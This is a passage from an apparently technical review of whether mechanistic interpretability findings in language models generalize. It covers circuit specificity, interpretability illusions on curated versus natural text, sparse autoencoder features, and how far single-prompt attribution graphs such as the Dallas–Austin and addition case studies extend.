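| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
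| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but not specific to their task. The reverse is true of neuron circuits, and using autoencoder features in one model gave much the same result as using neurons. The IOI neuron circuit was an exception, since ablating it didn't change accuracy on IOI at all. The components found only in the addition circuit were also an exception, since ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks.

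The component circuits overlap mainly because they contain the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

Ablating a whole circuit may be a limited test of specificity in Gemma 2 2B, because it probably removes most of the model's MLP blocks. The model has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the components has about 23. Li and Subramani report that over 90% of the model's EAP-IG circuits consist of MLP blocks. Removing that many would ruin almost any task, leaving little room for a difference between the damage to the circuit's own task and the damage to others. They partly address this by ablating only the components that one task's circuit has and another's lacks. Except for addition, this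 still did about as much damage to other tasks as to the circuit's own.

Li and Subramani argue that the 78% overlap Merullo and colleagues found may not show a shared algorithm, since some components are needed for every task. The concern is reasonable, but it applies less to Merullo and colleagues than to studies that report only an overlap. They compared attention heads, so shared MLP blocks can't explain the overlap. They also changed the inhibition heads and saw the predicted change in the mover heads, which is much better evidence of a shared algorithm than the overlap alone.

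Other evidence suggests that a few heads do have specific roles. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablated random groups of heads and used regression to identify the heads that mattered for a task. Setting the top five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero lowered accuracy on a set of word problems by 40.6 points, but lowered the average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. It also lowered accuracy on a different arithmetic test by 60.2 points.

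The two results are compatible because Bair and colleagues first set aside what they call *universal heads*. Removing one of these, head 1.29, lowered the same model's scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on programming and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. The model then answered every problem in one programming set with a function that checks for prime numbers. A researcher who tested only mathematics would have concluded that this was the most important mathematics head in the model.

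"The circuit for IOI" can mean the components that IOI needs, or the components that IOI needs and other tasks don't. An ablation test on IOI prompts is evidence only for the first claim. The list of components may also depend more on the method than on the task. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had 0.23.

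Tasks with different neuron circuits may still use the same computations. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports that activations from one task's circuit could sometimes restore performance on another task, even when the two circuits shared few neurons.

### When a local description is enough

Arguably, none of this makes the original descriptions wrong, because a description of what a component does on one task need not cover what it does elsewhere. On IOI prompts, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name, and it would still do so if it had other functions on other prompts. Woodward's account of limited domains supports this argument.

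The reply works for explaining what the model does on the tested prompts, but less well for the name researchers give to a head's role. "Lowers the logit of the name it attends to" describes the head's behaviour on these prompts, while "negative name mover" suggests that the head's purpose is to handle names. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning roles based on the heads' attention on the copying prompts in their own study, instead of borrowing published labels, because they held that roles depend on the inputs.

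A local description can also be accurate on the original prompts but too vague to predict what happens when the prompt changes slightly. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit uses a position signal, but they didn't know how the model represented position. Kissane and colleagues found that the signal mainly encodes whether the repeated name comes before or after the word "and". When they patched in the relevant signals from prompts with different names and extra text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the preference for the right name remained. When they only changed "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

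A component's behavior outside the studied task matters most when someone edits or removes the component, because the change affects every input. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task alone, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small looks like a defect, and removing it should strengthen the model's preference for the correct name. But McDougall and colleagues found that removing the head's direct effect raises the average loss on ordinary text and changes the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident overall.

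The damage an edit does to other tasks varies widely. Elhelo and Geva removed the heads in Pythia 12B that link countries to their capitals. Accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0%, while accuracy on unrelated control tasks stayed at about 90%. When they removed the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives, such as "fast" into "faster", accuracy fell from 91% to 20% on that task and from 92% to 63% on the control tasks. Both sets of heads were correctly described for the task studied, but only the control tasks showed which set was safer to remove.

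## From curated datasets to natural text

Most circuit descriptions come from *curated* data, meaning prompts that researchers wrote or selected for an experiment. Researchers usually hope the descriptions also apply to *natural text*, meaning text like the model's training data. A description that holds on curated prompts can mislead about natural text if the prompts omit or hold constant something that changes how the model works, or if the description's name implies a wider range of cases than the prompts included. A description can also be accurate but unimportant because the situation it describes is rare in natural text.

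### One neuron, three meanings

The best-known early example used only natural text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a Google language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers, one per neuron in its final layer. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences and a set of online novels. For each neuron they chose, they took the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most and looked for a common pattern.

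Neuron 221's top-activating sentences followed different patterns in different collections. In the Quora set, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have given the neuron a clear label that failed on the others.

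This was typical. Two annotators, who didn't know whether they were looking at top or random sentences, both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the 768-dimensional space produced patterns about as often as neurons (82%), so a convincing pattern isn't evidence that a neuron has a special role.

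Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could tell the collections apart accurately. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the sentences at the far end in any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The first two causes are somewhat like listing the ten northernmost towns in Italy and then in Chile. The towns on each list have a lot in common, but the two lists don't resemble each other, and a reader couldn't learn what "north" means from either.

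Some neurons did respond to the same thing in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one collection, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

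They recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for neurons that predict a particular next word, and found that the top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of a large mixed collection. This is a fairly weak check, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly only in certain contexts.

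### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A similar problem arises when researchers simplify a model to understand it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the type of each closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They then compressed the vectors that determine where the second layer attends by keeping only the dimensions that varied most, which is a common way to study an attention head.

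Four dimensions were enough for the compressed model to nearly match the original's predictions on new strings with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed model often disagreed with it. The compressed vectors seemed to keep rough information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lose finer details that the original needed on the harder strings.

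Another simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend to only one bracket at a time, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on very deeply nested strings. A good match on familiar inputs therefore doesn't show whether a simplified model will do worse or better than the original on unfamiliar ones. Fitting to more varied data might help with compression, but not here, because this simplification doesn't use any data.

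The compression results also held for four-layer models trained on Java. Compressed attention heads matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The worst case was a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. When the model had to repeat a word, compressing this head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on another language.

### Sparse features

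These results come from small or old models, and researchers have since developed other ways to interpret activations. Many turned to sparse autoencoders, whose features are often easier to label than neurons but have similar problems. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that they transferred inconsistently between datasets. Simple classifiers trained directly on the residual stream did better on data like their training data, but their results on other data also varied widely, so the difficulty isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

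A feature's label can also become wrong even when the model's activations barely change. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes to the input altered which concepts the features indicated, with little effect on the model's activations. The researchers designed these changes to mislead, so the result doesn't show how often labels fail on ordinary text.

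People often support a feature's label by showing that it predicts when the feature activates on new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish what the feature does in the model, and that even random structure can score highly on such tests.

### Missing cues

Friedman and colleagues' bracket strings contain only brackets, so a model must track the nesting to close them correctly. Code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next. Compression caused a clear mismatch on bracket strings nested more deeply than those in training, but no noticeable extra mismatch on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training. Friedman and colleagues suggest that these clues may explain this difference, though the two sets of models also differed in size.

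If they are right, someone who studied only the bracket strings would overestimate how much a model depends on exact nesting when it closes a bracket in real code. Curated datasets can also omit cues that make the task harder. The original IOI prompts never repeat Mary's name, so S2 hacking doesn't appear on them.

### Variables that stay fixed

A dataset can contain all the relevant cues but hold constant something that affects how the model uses them. To answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to track which name goes with which food. Earlier studies of lists with two or three pairs found strong evidence that models do this by position. The model locates pie in the second pair, then retrieves that pair's name.

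Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of 20 groups. In Gemma 2 2B, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Nobody could have discovered this from lists of two groups, which have no middle.

They found two other mechanisms by designing pairs of prompts on which each mechanism would give a different answer. One prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They patched the residual stream at the end of the second prompt into the first:

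| Mechanism | Information carried by the patch | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The question is about Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

Without the patch, the answer would be "tea". To check that the reflexive mechanism carries a pointer rather than the answer itself, they repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that didn't appear in the first prompt. The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched the layer just before retrieval, but it did when they patched the next layer, where the model had already retrieved the answer.

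Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each entry $i$ in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{lex}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring entries. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the position of $i_P$ in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single entry, by an amount that depends on that entry's position.

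On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities. An account that uses only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all 20 entries as equally likely, because it assigns all the probability to one entry, which is often the wrong one.

The new account also has limits. It held up well when the researchers inserted unrelated sentences between the pairs. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first entry, and the lexical mechanism weakened. The balance between the mechanisms therefore depends on text length as well as the number of entries.

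### Labels that are broader than the test

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL completes factual statements. They corrupted the subject's name and then restored the model's internal states one at a time. The outputs of MLP blocks in the middle layers at the last token of the name mattered most, so the researchers concluded that these blocks recall facts. Their evidence came from 1,209 statements that the model completed correctly.

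A model can complete a factual statement correctly without knowing the fact. It might answer that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined the 1,209 statements and judged that the model was likely to use such shortcuts on 510 of them. It also found 365 whose subjects were so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorized the fact.

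They therefore built separate datasets for exact recall, shortcuts and guesswork. For the shortcut dataset, they invented people, so the model couldn't have memorized anything about them. For the guesswork dataset, they chose answers that the model didn't repeat when they reworded the question. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP blocks.

But a mixture of 330 recall examples, 340 shortcut examples and 330 guesses reproduced the standard result, although the shortcut examples and guesses, 67% of the total, didn't support it on their own. A strong effect in a third of a sample can dominate the average. If restoring a state recovers 30% of the lost probability on recall examples and nothing on the other examples, the average is about 10%, which stands out if restoring other states has almost no effect.

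Saynova and colleagues don't claim that the earlier result arose this way, and they acknowledge that their filters let some questionable examples through. Their results support the original conclusion for exact recall, but it would be a mistake to apply that conclusion to every correct completion of a factual statement.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* addresses the same problem for circuits. Rai and colleagues had found that circuits often fail on variants of the same task. Their method groups examples by how similarly the model processes them, then looks for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and check whether the resulting circuits are faithful to different examples. This could separate recall from guesswork without anyone having to think of the distinction first.

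### Behaviour that is rare in natural text

A description of a component can be accurate for the cases it covers and still leave out most of what the component usually does. Suppose a description explains 90% of a head's effect in a situation that arises at one position in 10,000. That 90% doesn't measure what the head does at the other 9,999. Researchers discovered copy suppression in GPT-2 small's head 10.7 by looking at ordinary text, where IOI sentences are only a special case.

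Choosing the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can also give too much weight to rare text. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences that were on average farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of these lists. Readers of the lists would learn much more about how BERT responds to unusual questions, many of them with nested quotation marks, than about how it responds to typical ones. But these sentences didn't cause the illusion, because it persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the farthest 1% and even the farthest 10%.

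### An agreement circuit that mostly generalizes

Some circuits remain valid well beyond the data used to find them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit of only 18 MLP neurons and one attention head that Pythia-1B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. Ten neurons at the subject process its grammatical number, the head carries this information to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there adjust the verbs' scores.

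They found it with pairs of prompts such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", which differ only in the number of the subject. To test it, they ran the model on one prompt but gave the circuit's components their values from the other. They measured

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{swap}}{G_b - G_s}$$

where $G$ is the average log of how many times more probable the first prompt's verb is than the second's. $G_b$ is its value on the first prompt, $G_s$ its value on the second, and $G_{swap}$ its value on the first prompt after the swap. On new prompts of the original kind, these were 3.48, −3.48 and −2.29, which gives 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%. Changing the circuit's values thus had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself.

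| Test prompts | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original structure | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| New subjects | The lawyer near the doctors | 82% |
| New verbs | The guard near the doctors (runs/run) | 85% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the other noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Two adjectives before the other noun | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
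| Opening remark | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening place | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| Subject only | The guard | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

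The adverb is the clear exception. The model still strongly prefers the correct verb after "often", so it must rely partly on something outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the end of the prompt may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase.

The Wikipedia result is encouraging, and on those sentences, replacing the circuit's values with averages also removed 73% of the model's preference for the right verb. But the sample has only 80 sentences, with little variety. Every one begins with "The", and nearly all have a phrase such as "of the monument" after the subject, much like the original prompts. None has an adverb just before the verb, so the sample doesn't test the one known exception. We therefore can't infer from the 82% how much of the model's agreement behaviour across Wikipedia depends on this circuit.

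The test also leaves the rest of the model running normally, so it avoids the kind of ablation that caused S2 hacking, but it doesn't show that the circuit could do the task alone. Yao and colleagues don't present the circuit as complete, since another head also carries some of the information.

The result seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that different agreement templates produce almost separate circuits in GPT-2 small. They argue that this makes it less likely that adjusting one circuit can reliably steer a model's behaviour on a task, but Yao and colleagues used one circuit to control verb choice across several sentence structures. The models may simply differ. GPT-2 small's circuits may also transfer better than their low overlap suggests, because overlap doesn't measure what a circuit can do.

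The circuit may not even apply to the same model at an earlier stage of training. By about step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B already chose verbs well, but it relied mainly on a different attention head. The head that matters most in the fully trained model became the most important one by step 18,000, and the model's behaviour changed little.

### Why researchers still need curated data

Despite these cases, researchers have reason to keep using curated datasets, because natural text rarely lets them separate causes. Joshi and colleagues note that we can't test whether a model represents a text's sentiment separately from its topic unless we have cases where one changes without the other. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

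This defence of curated data seems right to me. Yao and colleagues could attribute a change in the verb to the subject's number because nothing else in the prompt changed. Even for their Wikipedia sentences, they had to write the opposite version of each by hand. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Saynova and colleagues also corrected earlier accounts by controlling their data more carefully. In the BERT study, by contrast, the natural sentences produced the illusion.

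Control doesn't make a sample representative, though, so experiments on curated prompts need additional checks. One is to sample cases of the same situation at random from natural text and write a minimally different version of each for patching. For verb agreement, this would mean sampling places where the model must predict a singular or plural verb, including those with adverbs. It would also mean recording how many cases can't be turned into a clean pair, since leaving them out without reporting them would make the sample curated again.

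Researchers could also record how often the situation arises in natural text and what the component does at randomly chosen positions, including those where it is only weakly active. This would address the problem of rare behaviour, which patching on selected sentences can't address. They should examine likely shortcuts, guesses and sentence structures separately before averaging, because a good overall score can hide a group on which the description fails. They should also use more than one collection of natural text, since Wikipedia, for example, contains little dialogue like that in novels and few questions like those on Quora.

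## From one prompt's attribution graph to a class of behaviour

Most circuits come from many prompts of one kind, but an *attribution graph* comes from a single prompt. It shows which internal features influenced which others when a model produced a particular token. Researchers can make one for almost any text, including text that fits no template. The tested domain is only that one prompt, so any claim about a kind of behaviour needs more evidence.

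### How researchers make a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for building attribution graphs. The researchers first train a *transcoder*, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks from their inputs, using only a few features at a time. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They train the transcoder on a broad range of text, so it isn't specific to any prompt, but only the features active on a prompt appear in that prompt's graph. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, an average of 235 of the 30 million features are active per token.

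Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives a *replacement model*, which is only a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model with two further changes:

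1. They hold the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at the values they had when the original model processed this prompt.
2. At each token and layer, they add an *error term*, which is the difference between the MLP block's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same algorithm, calls these "error terms unique to the given input". With both changes, the local model's output on the prompt matches the original's exactly. Even a useless transcoder would produce this match, with larger error terms, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve near one point and departs from it further away.

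Holding attention fixed makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. The strength of the connection from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of each unit of activation on the target. Both depend on the prompt. If an attention head gives the source's token 0.8 of its attention on this prompt and 0.2 on another, the part of $w_{s \to t}$ that passes through that head falls to about a quarter.

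The graph also doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On an IOI prompt, where the choice of name depends on where the Name Movers attend, such a graph would probably miss the most important step.

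A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, keeping the features that most influence the prompt's output. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour explained. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70 and one with 27 scored 0.58. Other methods involve a similar compromise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that in one study of sparse feature circuits, those small enough for the researchers to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

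Finally, the researchers group similar features by hand into *supernodes*. Their example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers group them because only the initial D matters for this prompt. On a prompt about digital cameras, the same three features might not belong together.

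### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also shows direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

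They tested this account by changing features in the original model:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento".

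Some of these results were almost certain in advance. Ameisen and colleagues explain that with attention held fixed, suppressing a feature nearly always has the predicted direct effect on the next one, because that effect follows from fixed weights. The real tests are the effects on later features and on the final answer. The swap is the most convincing of these because the predicted result is a specific new answer. But the researchers usually chose the layers where an intervention had the largest effect, and they often needed unusually strong changes, so the tests are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size.

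The results support the claim that Haiku's answer to this prompt depends partly on an internal representation of Texas. "The model reasons in two steps" could mean several wider things:

| Wider claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It does this for other cities | The same tests on a sample of cities, including obscure ones |
| It does this however the question is worded | The same tests on rewordings |
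| It does this for other kinds of question | Prompts about, say, the birthplace of a book's author |
| It relies more on the two steps than on the shortcut | A measurement of both routes on each prompt |

The last claim could be true for only some cities. If a city and its state capital often appear together in the training text, the model's answer might come mostly from the shortcut.

### Charting addition over 10,000 prompts

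Lindsey and colleagues' study of addition covers many more inputs. It starts from the graph for "calc: 36+59=", which shows Haiku using two kinds of route in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which indicates that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

The researchers then recorded how active each feature was on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with a on one axis and b on the other. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the grid describes the feature completely on that set of prompts, because it includes every case.

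The researchers also used the grids to correct mistakes. Based on examples in ordinary text, they had first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. The problem 32 + 53 separates the two descriptions, because its answer ends in 5 but neither number ends in 6 or 9.

A complete chart of the features still leaves part of how the model adds unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues report interventions on 36 + 59 whose results didn't all follow a simple rule. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91. However, they found that the connections between features across the whole set of problems had the same general structure as the original graph, which makes it much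 more likely that the model solves the other problems in a similar way.

The 6 + 9 feature is also active in text that contains no addition problem. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year 1995, which it can work out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998. They found such cases by inspecting text on which the feature was active, so the cases show that the model reuses the feature, but not how often it adds this way outside the "calc:" prompts.

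### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in the successful cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the case studies "existence proofs" and a biased sample, and they can't guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere.

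It is hard to say how common a mechanism is when three-quarters of prompts yield no clear attribution graph. Suppose researchers try 100 prompts, get a clear graph for 25, and find a two-step route in 20 of those. They could report that the model used two steps in 80% of the clear cases. But without assumptions about the other 75 prompts, they can say only that the share across all 100 is between 20% and 95%.

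The unclear cases probably differ from the clear ones. Graphs are uninformative when the important step is a choice of where to attend, so published examples are likely to underrepresent such mechanisms. Graphs also fail when error terms dominate. When a request to write malware had scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

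Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Long chains of features therefore need more checking than single connections, even on the original prompt.

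### From one graph to a wider claim

Researchers have four main ways to generalize from a graph:

| Method | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Make graphs for a sample of prompts and count | A mechanism appears in a certain share of such prompts | How much the answers depend on it |
| Predict the effects of interventions on new prompts | The same features can control the output there | Whether the model normally uses them there |
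| Combine graphs from many prompts | Certain features or connections recur | Whether they are enough to produce the behaviour |
| Study weights that don't depend on the input | Certain features could affect one another on any input | Whether they are ever active together |

#### Counting

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) made counting much cheaper by having a language model, GPT-5 mini, label and group the features. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph, whereas annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. The researchers applied this method to Gemma 2 2B's graphs for 100 questions like the Dallas one, 50 about US states and 50 about countries. The annotator found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found that two contained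 suitable features the annotator had missed.

Patel and colleagues also showed that the groups affect the answers. Setting a group to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised the probability. This helps address the concern that GPT-5 mini, which could see the question, was biased towards finding a "Texas" group. The interventions had the same effects even on questions that Gemma got wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the intermediate step was missing.

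This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B regularly uses an intermediate step on questions of this kind. It doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes, and it can't establish how often Haiku uses two steps, because Haiku is a different model.

Automation also makes it easier to search for striking examples. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another model choose the ten most interesting, of which they themselves judged two interesting. In one, Gemma completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the text doesn't mention water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. This example suggests that Gemma can plan in this way, but we can't infer from it how often Gemma does, because the researchers selected the graph for being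 interesting.

#### Predicting interventions

An attribution graph is more useful if it predicts behaviour on prompts that weren't used to make it. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", can become active before it starts the second line. When they injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

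These features can control the ending of many poems, but that does not show that Haiku normally plans its rhymes. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

Interventions can also transfer between languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They suppressed the antonym features and injected synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language each time. But this worked only when the injected features were about four times as active as on the prompt they came from, so it may not reflect how the model behaves when those features are active at normal strength.

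#### Combining graphs

The simplest way to combine graphs is to count the features they share, but this can make a mechanism look less general than it is. In the three-language example, 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The transcoder can also split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of sharing they find as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalizes.

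Comparing supernodes with the same label avoids this problem but can create the opposite one, because two supernodes labelled "Texas" might contain different features with different effects.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by what they do across a whole set of prompts. Their features are the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so they don't need a transcoder. For each prompt, they compare two neurons by which input tokens activate them and by which output tokens they promote. The overall similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is

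$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,u_c\,v_c}{u_c + v_c}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose graphs contain both neurons, and $u_c$ and $v_c$ are their input and output similarities on prompt $c$, with negative values set to zero. If the inputs have a similarity of 0.9 but the outputs only 0.1, the formula gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This keeps neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects out of the same group.

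On the Dallas prompt, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a group for the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as we would expect if it had completed the first step but not the second. The fall to 52.7% is harder to interpret, because the remaining probability could come from the shortcut or from information about Texas in other groups.

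A group found this way may not be general. The formula averages only over prompts where both neurons appear, so a high similarity could come from a single prompt. Arora and colleagues also report the full set of interventions for only three prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes a related approach, grouping features by their activations on extra prompts written by a language model.

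Overlap between circuits from different prompts needs a baseline, and *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one for models that rate text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after rewording one task's instruction had an edge overlap of 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random circuits by less than 5%, so rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than changing the sample did. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that graphs for a concept share a stable core of features across prompts. However, its overlap of about 0.9 is between graphs for neighbouring layers on the same prompt, so it doesn't measure stability across prompts.

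Researchers can also compare the shapes of graphs without matching their features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural patterns that predict errors. Such patterns could help detect errors even if nobody knew which mechanism caused the errors.

### Query circuits

Attribution graphs describe a replacement model, which may work differently from the original. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) instead look for the connections that matter for one prompt among the original model's own attention heads and MLP blocks. Franco and colleagues also work with the original model, tracing how attention links "state" to "Dallas" in Gemma 2 2B.

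Wu and Barez found that on IOI, circuits made for single prompts described those prompts less well than a circuit made for the whole task. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the single-prompt circuits recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of its overall performance. They attribute this partly to noise in the edge scores, and averaging over many prompts reduces that noise.

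Their solution is to make several circuits and keep the best:

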